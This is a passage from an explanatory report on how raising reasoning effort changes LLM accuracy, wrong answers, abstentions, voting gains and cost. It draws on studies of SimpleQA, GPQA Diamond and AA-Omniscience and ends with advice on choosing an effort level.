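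A separate study of stated confidence supports the same idea. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models how sure they were of their answers on five tests, including SimpleQA, MMLU and GPQA. The models became more overconfident as reasoning effort rose from low to high, especially on questions they got wrong.

More reasoning can also lead a model to decline more often. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 4.4 percentage points lower at high effort than at low. In 93% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly. In both directions, longer reasoning mostly changed whether the model answered.

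Training may explain why many models tend to answer rather than abstain. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such rewards train models to answer when they should decline. It cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets on which reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining, averaged over only two pairs of models.

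Tests that report only accuracy encourage models to guess instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The o4-mini model gets 24% of questions right, gets 75% wrong and declines 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right, gets 26% wrong and declines 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

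AA-Omniscience avoids this by subtracting points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads the test with a net score of 54, compared with 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and leaves most of the rest unanswered.

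Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it is not comparable with the one in Zhao and colleagues' study. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get right, while Zhao and colleagues divide them by all questions.

### A larger test on rare facts

Wrong answers don't always increase with effort. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They ran gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels on a sample of 150,001 facts, with eight attempts at each. These are the results in Arabic, for the 125,408 facts with enough finished attempts at every level:

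| Effort | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% | 82 |
| Medium | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% | 370 |
| High | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% | 1,499 |

Here, more effort reduced wrong answers by seven points. The model declined almost no questions at low effort, so longer reasoning could turn few abstentions into mistakes. The increase in wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on a model that declines many questions at low effort, which their prompt encouraged.

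Raising effort from low to medium added 3.7 points of accuracy for about 290 extra tokens, while raising it from medium to high added 2.2 points for about 1,130 extra tokens. The second gain may be overstated, because almost half of all high-effort attempts ran into the 8,000-token limit, and the table leaves out facts for which too few attempts finished.

Aijaz and colleagues also measured how many tokens the model spent reasoning about known and unknown facts. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the finished attempts were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. At its default effort in Arabic, gpt-oss-120b spent an average of 210 tokens on known facts and 412 on unknown ones. At every effort level, more than 99% of the tokens it spent on unknown facts went to attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Most attempts at unknown facts fail by definition, but nearly a quarter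 could have succeeded.

Results on questions with no true answer are also mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to things that don't exist, found that reasoning models gave more false answers than conventional ones. But more reasoning effort did not increase false answers, and gpt-oss-20b gave fewer at medium effort than at low. Unfinished replies may explain part of that drop, because the model often exceeded the token limit at medium and high effort.

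### Taking a vote

Zhao and colleagues also tried voting with five of the models, taking the most common of up to 15 answers to the same question. Using 15 times the tokens did not change o3-mini's accuracy. GPT-5 mini gained about one point on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, at four points.

Unlike longer reasoning, voting reduced wrong answers for all five models, by about 5 points for o3-mini and 8 for GPT-5 mini. Most of those answers became abstentions, probably because a model unsure of a date may guess a different year each time, so "I don't know" gets more votes than any one year.

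Multiple-choice questions offer only a few options, so a model's wrong answers coincide more often. Suppose a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 45% of the time. A vote over many attempts will almost always return that wrong option. If the two percentages were swapped, the vote would almost always be right. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent on each question, but it raises accuracy only if the model's most common answer is right on enough questions.

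*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without reasoning training on GPQA Diamond. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses.

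Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose with reasoning from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 60% to 75% on MMLU-Pro. But with reasoning on, the model was usually wrong on fewer questions, and majority voting over several answers did not become less useful overall.

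A short formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why similar mistakes limit voting. If each of N answers is right with probability p, and any two are correlated by ρ, then

variance of the share that is right = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 answers have the same variance as about three independent ones, and adding more answers can never reduce the variance below that of 3.3 independent ones.

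Taking a vote among different models doesn't necessarily add correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Agreement is therefore only a weak sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the correlation between agreement and correctness never exceeded 0.6 in any of 12 combinations of model and test.

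### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain why neither longer reasoning nor voting adds many correct answers. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, so a question with four equally likely answers has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information I(A; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about A.

Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T the text it generates while reasoning and R its final reply. Without search or other tools, the correct answer can affect the reply only through this chain:

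A → M → T → R

The facts influence the model during training. After that, each new token depends only on the question, the text so far, the model's fixed weights and chance. If Mylopoulos had received his fellowship in a different year but training had produced exactly the same model, the model would be just as likely to write any given piece of reasoning. Its reasoning therefore can't reveal which of the two years is correct.

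A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, turns this into a limit. For any given question,

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

A model's reply can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model already has. Voting among several replies has the same limit, because they all come from the same model.

Fano's inequality converts the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, Zhao and colleagues' version is

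chance of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

If the model contains no information about the answer, I(A; M) is zero, so with four options the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/2, or 50%. The table compares this limit with the error rate from blind guessing.

| Possible answers | Minimum error from the formula | Error from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |

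The formula is loose because a model with no information can't beat blind guessing. The gap comes from two simplifications in the proof, which splits the uncertainty left after the reply into whether the reply is right and, if it is wrong, which answer is correct. The proof allows a full bit for the first part and all m answers for the second, since "I don't know" rules none of them out.

Both allowances are too large for a blind guess among four options. The guess has a 75% chance of being wrong, so learning whether it is wrong provides only 0.81 bits of information, and a wrong guess leaves three options, not four. The exact total is 0.81 + 0.75 × log₂ 3, or 2.00 bits. This equals the original uncertainty, so the minimum error without the simplifications is exactly 75%.

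The looseness matters most for multiple-choice tests. Ruling out two of four options provides one bit of information, and the formula then gives a minimum error rate of zero. But a model that knew nothing else would still be wrong half the time. The formula is more useful for open questions with many possible answers.

### What the limit leaves open

The proof assumes "arbitrary facts", meaning that every candidate answer is equally likely and no other fact gives a clue. A stranger's birthday nearly fits this assumption, but most test questions offer some clues. A person's name may suggest a nationality, a list of kings helps identify the tenth, and multiple-choice options can also give clues.

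Zhao and colleagues relax part of the assumption in an appendix by replacing log₂ m in the numerator with the actual uncertainty. If one of four options has a 70% chance of being right and the others have 10% each, the uncertainty is 1.36 bits instead of 2. The minimum error for a model with no further information then falls from 50% to 18%. Picking the most likely option would give an error rate of 30%.

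They also note that many questions require both recall and reasoning. A model that has stored the half-life of iodine-131 may still need reasoning to calculate how much remains after 24 days. Gains from this kind of reasoning are consistent with the limit, because the model already has the information it needs.

The knowledge a model has stored limits the accuracy it can reach by reasoning, but models level off below that limit, so it doesn't predict where a curve will flatten. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, about 12% of the facts were ones GPT-5 had stored but could not recall, even with thinking. Better training might make some of them recallable, as it did when Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia. The plateau therefore reflects both missing knowledge and how current models retrieve what they have stored.

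The limit helps explain the trade-off with wrong answers. Suppose a model can get at most 40% of a set of questions right, however long it reasons. If it attempts 60% of the questions, it must get at least 20% of the full set wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 90%, it must get at least 50% of the set wrong.

### The same model with a search tool

A search tool adds information from outside the model, so the limit rises to what the model and the tool contain together. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each of which links several obscure clues. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that someone who shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal wrote a 2023 article on the film's allegory.

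With search, raising reasoning effort increased accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Part of the gain with search probably came from running more searches, so that gain doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer about the same evidence.

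### Whether long reasoning lowers accuracy

Some researchers make the stronger claim that accuracy falls when a model reasons for too long. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report such a fall in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They applied budget forcing to three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. All the questions were mathematical, ranging from school problems to competition problems.

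In one example, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3% as researchers forced the model to keep reasoning to almost 16,000 tokens.

Their explanation is that forced reasoning makes answers more varied. They illustrate it with answers on a number line, where the reward is highest at the correct value and falls off on either side in a bell curve. If the model's typical answer is a distance d from the correct one, and s is the sum of the variances of the answers and the reward curve, then

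average reward = 1/√(2πs) × exp(−d² / 2s)

When s is small, nearly all answers cluster in the wrong place, so more variety helps some reach the target. The average reward peaks when s = d² and falls as the answers spread too widely. The team confirmed only for the smallest model that answers became more varied with each "Wait". The illustration also gives partial credit for near misses. The mathematics tests don't, and a multiple-choice test has no near misses, because option B is no nearer to C than A is.

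*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also reports that under budget forcing, accuracy first rises with output length, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. Althoubi points out that turning on ordinary reasoning made Qwen3's wrong answers more alike. The wider spread of answers that Ghosal and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from forcing a model past its natural stopping point, which selecting "high" instead of "low" effort does not do.

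*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows that longer reasoning can lower accuracy without budget forcing, on tasks designed to cause this. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was probabilities and to about 80% when it was code. OpenAI's o3 did not get worse at higher effort with either distraction.

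Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress and less to hours of study, the best predictor. Giving the model a few worked examples largely corrected this. Asking for longer reasoning had mixed effects on the third task, logic puzzles with many linked clues.

The team also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Accuracy often fell more with length in this comparison. On the fruit questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1 got about 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest. Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but the model may have reasoned for longer because an attempt had already gone wrong.

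Gema and colleagues found no such losses on standard arithmetic tests, including the school problems on which Ghosal and colleagues' models declined. The two studies used different models and different methods. Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning but did not block the model from stopping.

None of these tasks tests closed-book recall. The closest knowledge test is PubMedQA with the abstract supplied, where forcing Gemma models to keep reflecting made them abandon answers they had already found in the text. The evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy without documents is weak. In Zhao and colleagues' study, accuracy fluctuated rather than steadily declining when models had to continue after as many as 12 "Waits". In Aijaz and colleagues' test, the share of facts that gpt-oss-120b recalled in English rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.2% at medium, then fell 0.3 points at high,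 while in Arabic it kept rising. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh on AA-Omniscience, a difference small enough to be chance.

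## What higher effort costs, and how to choose a level

Extra reasoning is worth buying if the additional correct answers are worth more than the additional tokens. To compare two effort levels, a buyer can calculate what each additional correct answer costs:

price per extra correct answer = extra cost ÷ extra correct answers

The Token Economy Score compares accuracy with a multiple of the token count. This formula instead gives an amount of money, which the buyer can compare with what an answer is worth.

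### A thousand questions at three levels

The table shows what gpt-oss-120b's reasoning would cost per 1,000 questions in Aijaz and colleagues' test of rare facts, at $10 per million tokens. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives that as OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Sol's output. At a lower price per token, every dollar figure would fall in proportion.

| Effort | Correct answers | Cost of reasoning | Average cost per correct answer | Price per extra correct answer |
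|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 179 | $0.82 | 0.5 cents | – |
| Medium | 216 | $3.70 | 1.7 cents | 8 cents |
| High | 238 | $14.99 | 6.3 cents | 51 cents |

Each of the 22 correct answers gained between medium and high effort costs more than six times as much as each of the 37 gained between low and medium. This increase isn't visible in the average cost per correct answer. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports such averages for Claude Sonnet 5 on competition mathematics, with 8.7 cents per correct answer at high effort and 7.7 cents with no effort setting in the request. A buyer can't tell from this one-cent difference what the additional correct answers cost.

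The first few hundred reasoning tokens can add correct answers at low cost. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens per question. At $10 per million tokens, reasoning on 1,000 questions would cost $4.77 and yield 213 more correct answers, or about two cents each. O4-mini's accuracy barely changed between low and high effort, so paying for more reasoning would have yielded few additional correct answers.

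Wrong answers matter too, if someone may act on them. Higher effort then pays only if

value of a correct answer × extra correct − harm of a wrong answer × extra wrong > extra cost

According to Zhao and colleagues' figures, raising GPT-5's effort above its lowest reasoning setting on 1,000 SimpleQA questions would cost more and produce about 90 more wrong answers, but almost no more correct ones.

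### Cost and waiting time by level

OpenAI notes that higher effort lets a model use more tokens but doesn't change the price per token. On Artificial Analysis' main index, GPT-6 Astra costs $1.42 per task at low effort and $6.24 at max, 4.4 times as much. For Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive effort level costs 2.9 times as much as the cheapest, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. For Claude Opus 5.5, it costs about ten times as much.

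These ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts, which depend on the tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max. The price per token has not changed since, but the cost per task is nearly twice as high on a newer version of the index. Knowledge questions cost a different amount, because most of the index consists of other kinds of task.

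The top level is often poor value even on the index. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 65 points at xhigh for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76. On the current version of the index, it scores 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. Max raised Fable 5.1's accuracy on AA-Omniscience by one percentage point, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports the same gain for Claude Opus 5. Each score comes from a single attempt at each of about 3,000 questions, so either gain could be chance.

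Waiting time can cost more than tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, by Sun, Kwon and colleagues (October 2026), adds it to the bill:

full cost = token cost + hourly wage × tokens generated ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

The average American wage across all occupations is $33.54 an hour. GPT-6 Astra generates 45 to 49 tokens per second, so at that wage, waiting for a million tokens uses about $200 of a person's time, four times the $50 OpenAI charges for them. The table applies the same wage to Artificial Analysis' measurements of how long GPT-6 Astra takes to start answering.

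| Effort | Wait before the answer begins | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 seconds | 3 cents |
| Medium | 6 seconds | 6 cents |
| High | 37 seconds | 34 cents |
| Xhigh | 97 seconds | 90 cents |
| Max | 200 seconds | $1.87 |

Raising the effort from high to xhigh adds a minute of waiting, but it did not improve GPT-6 Astra's net score on AA-Omniscience. Going from xhigh to max adds well over a minute and a half more, and it did not improve the score on GPQA Diamond. These waits are lost time only if the person does nothing else in the meantime. For a batch of questions that runs overnight, only the token price matters.

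### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, which is an economist's term for something whose buyers can't tell how much they needed, even after using it, as with some car repairs. A user who gets a correct answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. To find out, Sun and colleagues ran eight models on the same questions at several effort levels.

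Each model tried all 198 GPQA Diamond questions four times at each effort level. The output limit was 128,000 tokens, so cut-off replies probably had little effect on the scores. The table gives average accuracy in percent for seven of the models. The top level is "max" for GLM-5.2, Inkling and Kimi K3, and "xhigh" for the others.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Top level | Average cost per 1,000 answers |
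|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 | $2.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 | $31.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 | $58.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.7 | – | – | 89.4 | 91.9 | $53.30 |
| Inkling | 67.4 | 65.3 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 87.9 | $26.50 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 84.2 | – | 91.5 | 94.3 | $63.30 |

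The eighth model, a newer version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 73.4% with reasoning off, 89.8% at low effort and 89.9% at high effort. Low effort therefore provided nearly all of the gain from reasoning. DeepSeek's own scores for V4 didn't show how much of that gain needed high effort.

The three GPT-5.6 models also made their largest gain between the none and low effort settings. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling instead scored slightly lower at low effort than with reasoning off. They may have done more of their working in the visible answer when reasoning was off. Sonnet 5 also scored lower at low effort on AIME 2026, with 72.3% compared with 79.7% with reasoning off, and it is very unlikely to have solved 79.7% of competition problems without any working.

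Going from the second-highest effort level to the highest added between 0.8 and 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond for the seven models in the table. Most of those gains are small enough to be chance individually, but if the highest level made no difference, the probability of all seven models gaining would be only 1 in 128, so it probably does help a little on this benchmark.

The last column is each model's total GPQA bill divided by its number of answers, so it averages over all effort levels. The total bill also limits how much an extra correct answer could have cost. Running GPT-5.6 Sol at all five levels cost $125.90, with 792 answers at each level. Even if xhigh had accounted for the whole bill, it would have cost $159 per 1,000 questions. Xhigh gets 21 more questions right per 1,000 than low does, so each extra correct answer cost at most about $7.60. The same method gives maximums of $2.60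 for Claude Sonnet 5, 59 cents for Inkling (from low to max) and 16 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The true prices are lower, and these limits are too loose to rank the models. They do show that the top level can be worth its price on questions like these even if a wrong answer isn't very harmful, provided that nobody is waiting for the response. The estimate for Sol is the least certain, because its gain of 2.1 points could be partly chance. If the true gain were close to zero, the price of each extra correct answer would have no upper limit.

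### Questions that higher effort loses

A model can solve more questions overall at a higher effort level and still fail some that it solved at a lower one. Sun and colleagues count a question as solved if at least one of four attempts at each level is right. Between low and medium effort, Inkling gained 21 GPQA questions and lost five, for a net gain of 16.

Chance alone could easily produce five losses. A model guessing blindly among four options at both levels has a 68% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts at the first level, and a 32% chance of then failing all four at the second. It would therefore lose about 22% of such questions with no change in ability, so 23 of them would produce about five losses on average. Inkling still got about 19% of its answers wrong at medium effort, the equivalent of 37 questions, so it could well have been guessing on 23.

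A model can solve a question at lower effort and fail it at higher effort, even when the extra effort improves its odds. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 30% to 40%, the model still has a 10% chance of solving the question at least once at the lower level and failing every attempt at the higher one.

Reversals, where higher effort fails on a task that lower effort solved, are not enough reason on their own to prefer a lower level. The paper's abstract says that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved", which could suggest that the extra reasoning caused the failures, but the paper itself describes them only as observed reversals. It reports that they are less apparent on GPQA and AIME than on coding tasks, and that in a check with four runs per coding task they occurred at rates comparable to chance. The paper correctly argues that a user gets only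 one run and can't benefit from an average, but running the same level twice would also lose some questions.

### Spending on questions that every level solves

The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of tasks that a model solved at every effort level. Across the two question sets and two coding benchmarks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They conclude that the effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier on cost than a limit that the model can stay well below on easy questions.

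DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also wrote longer responses at higher effort, even on recall questions. But some of the extra output on GPQA may have been useful. If a model answered a question correctly in one of four attempts at low effort and in all four at high effort, the question counts as solved at both levels, although someone asking once would be much more likely to get a correct answer at high effort. A stricter comparison would use only questions that the model got right every time at low effort.

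Higher effort can make coding agents more expensive by adding model calls, each of which reprocesses everything that came before. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol made 28.4 calls per task at xhigh effort, up from 14.7 at low, and its input tokens cost more than three times as much. Turning reasoning off can also raise costs if the agent then needs more calls. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna needed about four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort, so it cost 4.6 times as much. Neither effect applies to closed-book questions, which take one call each.

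Scores for coding agents can also exaggerate the benefit of higher effort. In one benchmark, the correct fix was still in the project's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed that history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

### A small model at high effort or a large one at low

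On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0% at low effort. At xhigh effort, Terra scored 89.8% and Luna, the cheapest of the three, scored 90.0%. These differences are within the margin of error, so the choice between Sol at low and Luna at xhigh depends mostly on price and speed.

Luna is probably cheaper than Sol, even at a higher effort level. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, an OpenAI forum post, output costs $20 per million tokens for Sol and $1.20 for Luna, so Luna costs less unless it uses about 17 times as many tokens. The *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* gives token counts at every effort level, but for a single drawing request, not a knowledge question. Luna used 7,072 tokens at xhigh, about 2.6 times the 2,772 that Sol used at low. At the prices above, Luna's drawing would cost 0.8 cents and Sol's 5.5 cents.

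At launch, Luna's drawing cost about half as much as Sol's. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80% and Sol's output price by a third, so Luna's drawing now costs less than a sixth as much as Sol's. Price comparisons like this go out of date quickly. Someone waiting for the result might still prefer Sol, because it used fewer tokens, which usually means a shorter wait.

A larger model doesn't always cost more per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 at high and xhigh effort outperformed Sonnet 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost less. A more capable model may use fewer tokens to finish a task, which can outweigh a higher price per token.

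For pure recall, the evidence more clearly favors switching to a stronger model over raising effort. *Exstill* cites a finding that extra computation at answer time can let a small model beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model can already partly solve. That excludes questions about facts it never stored. On SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash at max effort scored well below the larger V4 Pro with reasoning off. On AA-Omniscience in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored one point higher at max than at xhigh, and Claude Fable 5 at max scored four points higher still. On the main index at max effort, Fable 5 cost about a third more per task than Opus 5 ($3.14 versus $2.34).

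### Letting the model choose

An ideal system would use little reasoning effort on easy questions and more on hard ones. Some products are already designed to do this. For example, GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex the request seems and which tools it needs.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can choose its own effort level. Before the model attempted a task, they showed it the task and the available levels, and asked it to reply with only the lowest level that would still let it succeed. Its choices were not consistently better than random ones. The published comparisons cover coding and terminal tasks, where the difficulty may become clear only after work begins. A model might judge short factual questions better, but the study provides no evidence of this.

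Training can build the choice into the model. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, added a sentence such as "Let's spend 60% effort" to each training question. The model attempted the question 16 times, and the training software set a length limit based on its own correct attempts:

limit = effort × 2.5 × average length of correct attempts

If correct attempts average 400 tokens, the limit at 60% effort is 600. A correct answer gets the full reward if it uses 500 tokens and no reward if it uses 700. If every attempt fails, there is no limit, so the model can still explore. Hard questions therefore get longer limits than easy ones without anyone labeling their difficulty.

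In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method used only about 20% of all tokens on the easier half of the mathematics problems. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, it cut reasoning on mathematics to about a third of its former length without lowering accuracy. But the training data was all mathematics. On GPQA and MMLU, the trained model also used far fewer tokens, but it was less accurate than the original model. A model that learns to judge difficulty from mathematics may stop reasoning too soon on factual questions.

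### Starting low and escalating

The best policy in Sun and colleagues' study, called naïve laddering, starts at the lowest reasoning level and retries at the highest only if the first answer is wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, it saved a median of 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 25.3% on AIME, and it never had a lower success rate.

Laddering saves so much because few questions need a second attempt. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol answers 910 of 1,000 GPQA questions correctly, leaving only 90 to retry. If xhigh cost five times as much as low on every question, laddering would cost 29% as much as using xhigh throughout. Actual savings are smaller because the questions the model misses at low effort are harder and take more tokens than average to retry.

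The accuracy result is less impressive than it sounds. Sun and colleagues calculated it from existing runs and counted a question as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort attempt was right, so laddering could not score below the highest level. Laddering also allows a second attempt, which a fixed level does not. On a four-option question, two independent random guesses include the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 25% for one guess.

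On a separate set of coding tasks, the team allowed a second attempt under every policy. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% of the tasks with two low-effort attempts, 76.8% with a low-effort attempt followed by one at xhigh (laddering), and 79.9% with two at xhigh. Laddering was less accurate than two xhigh attempts but still good value, at $3.80 per task compared with $6.04.

The larger problem is checking the answer. A programmer can run tests to see whether code works, but the only check on GPQA was the answer key, which someone who needs to ask the question wouldn't have. The policy could still work for the calculation in a knowledge question, since software can confirm that 24 divided by 8 is 3, but not for a fact such as the eight-day half-life of iodine-131, which software can't confirm from the question alone.

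### What could stand in for the answer key

The simplest trigger for a retry is the model's own "I don't know". It works better the more often a model declines when it can't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at max effort, meaning Astra gave a wrong answer to about half the questions it failed to get right. It declined most of the rest and got some partly right, so the trigger could prompt a retry on at most 49% of its failures. The same limit is 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a reported hallucination rate of 92%, and 89% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a rate of 11%.

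Retrying at higher effort may be the wrong response when a model answers "I don't know". Most of the new wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found at high effort came from questions that the models had declined to answer at low effort. Retrying only those questions would therefore apply the extra reasoning where it adds the most wrong answers. A search tool is a better second step because it can supply the missing fact.

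Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, so their stated confidence can mislead. A model's internal probabilities are no more reliable, since many finished runs in Carlon and colleagues' tests gave the correct option almost no probability. A rule that raised effort only for uncertain answers would miss those mistakes.

Checking whether samples agree takes more compute, because the model has to answer each question at least twice at low effort before we can decide whether to escalate. It also misses many errors on multiple-choice tests. By Althoubi's figures for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GPQA Diamond, if both attempts at a question were wrong, the answers would differ only 23% of the time. Wrong answers vary more on open questions, such as those asking for dates, so disagreement is a better warning there, but more effort often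 doesn't help on those questions.

None of these studies tested a full escalation policy using one of these signals, so the savings on real knowledge questions are unknown. An imperfect signal would save less than the 41.5% that Sun and colleagues found, because it would retry some correct answers at higher effort and miss some wrong ones.

### Picking a fixed level

Without a reliable check, most users have to pick one level for all their knowledge questions. OpenAI's default for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol is medium, which is a reasonable starting point but applies to every kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on GPQA Diamond at medium than at low, whereas Inkling gained 16 points from the same step. A recommendation to use low or medium for knowledge questions therefore makes sense only for a particular model.

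*Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a personal blog post based on Artificial Analysis data, chooses GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort for writing, research and coding. But its figures make medium look like better value. Going from low to medium adds five index points for an extra 11 cents per task, while medium to high adds one point for an extra 14 cents. The author prefers high because it gives the model more room on difficult tasks, which is less of an advantage for short factual questions.

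A better method is to collect a few hundred questions of the kind the user asks, with known answers, and run them at two or three effort levels. The user can then calculate the price per extra correct answer and count the extra wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions would make a misleading sample for someone who normally asks questions without answer options.

Setting the level explicitly is safer than relying on the default. Moon found that leaving out the effort setting has different effects on different models, even those from the same provider. For Claude Sonnet 5, asking for high effort cost about one cent more per call than leaving the setting out.

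The test also needs repeating when the model changes, because a level that was too expensive on one model may be affordable on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the successor at $10 and GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents. OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.
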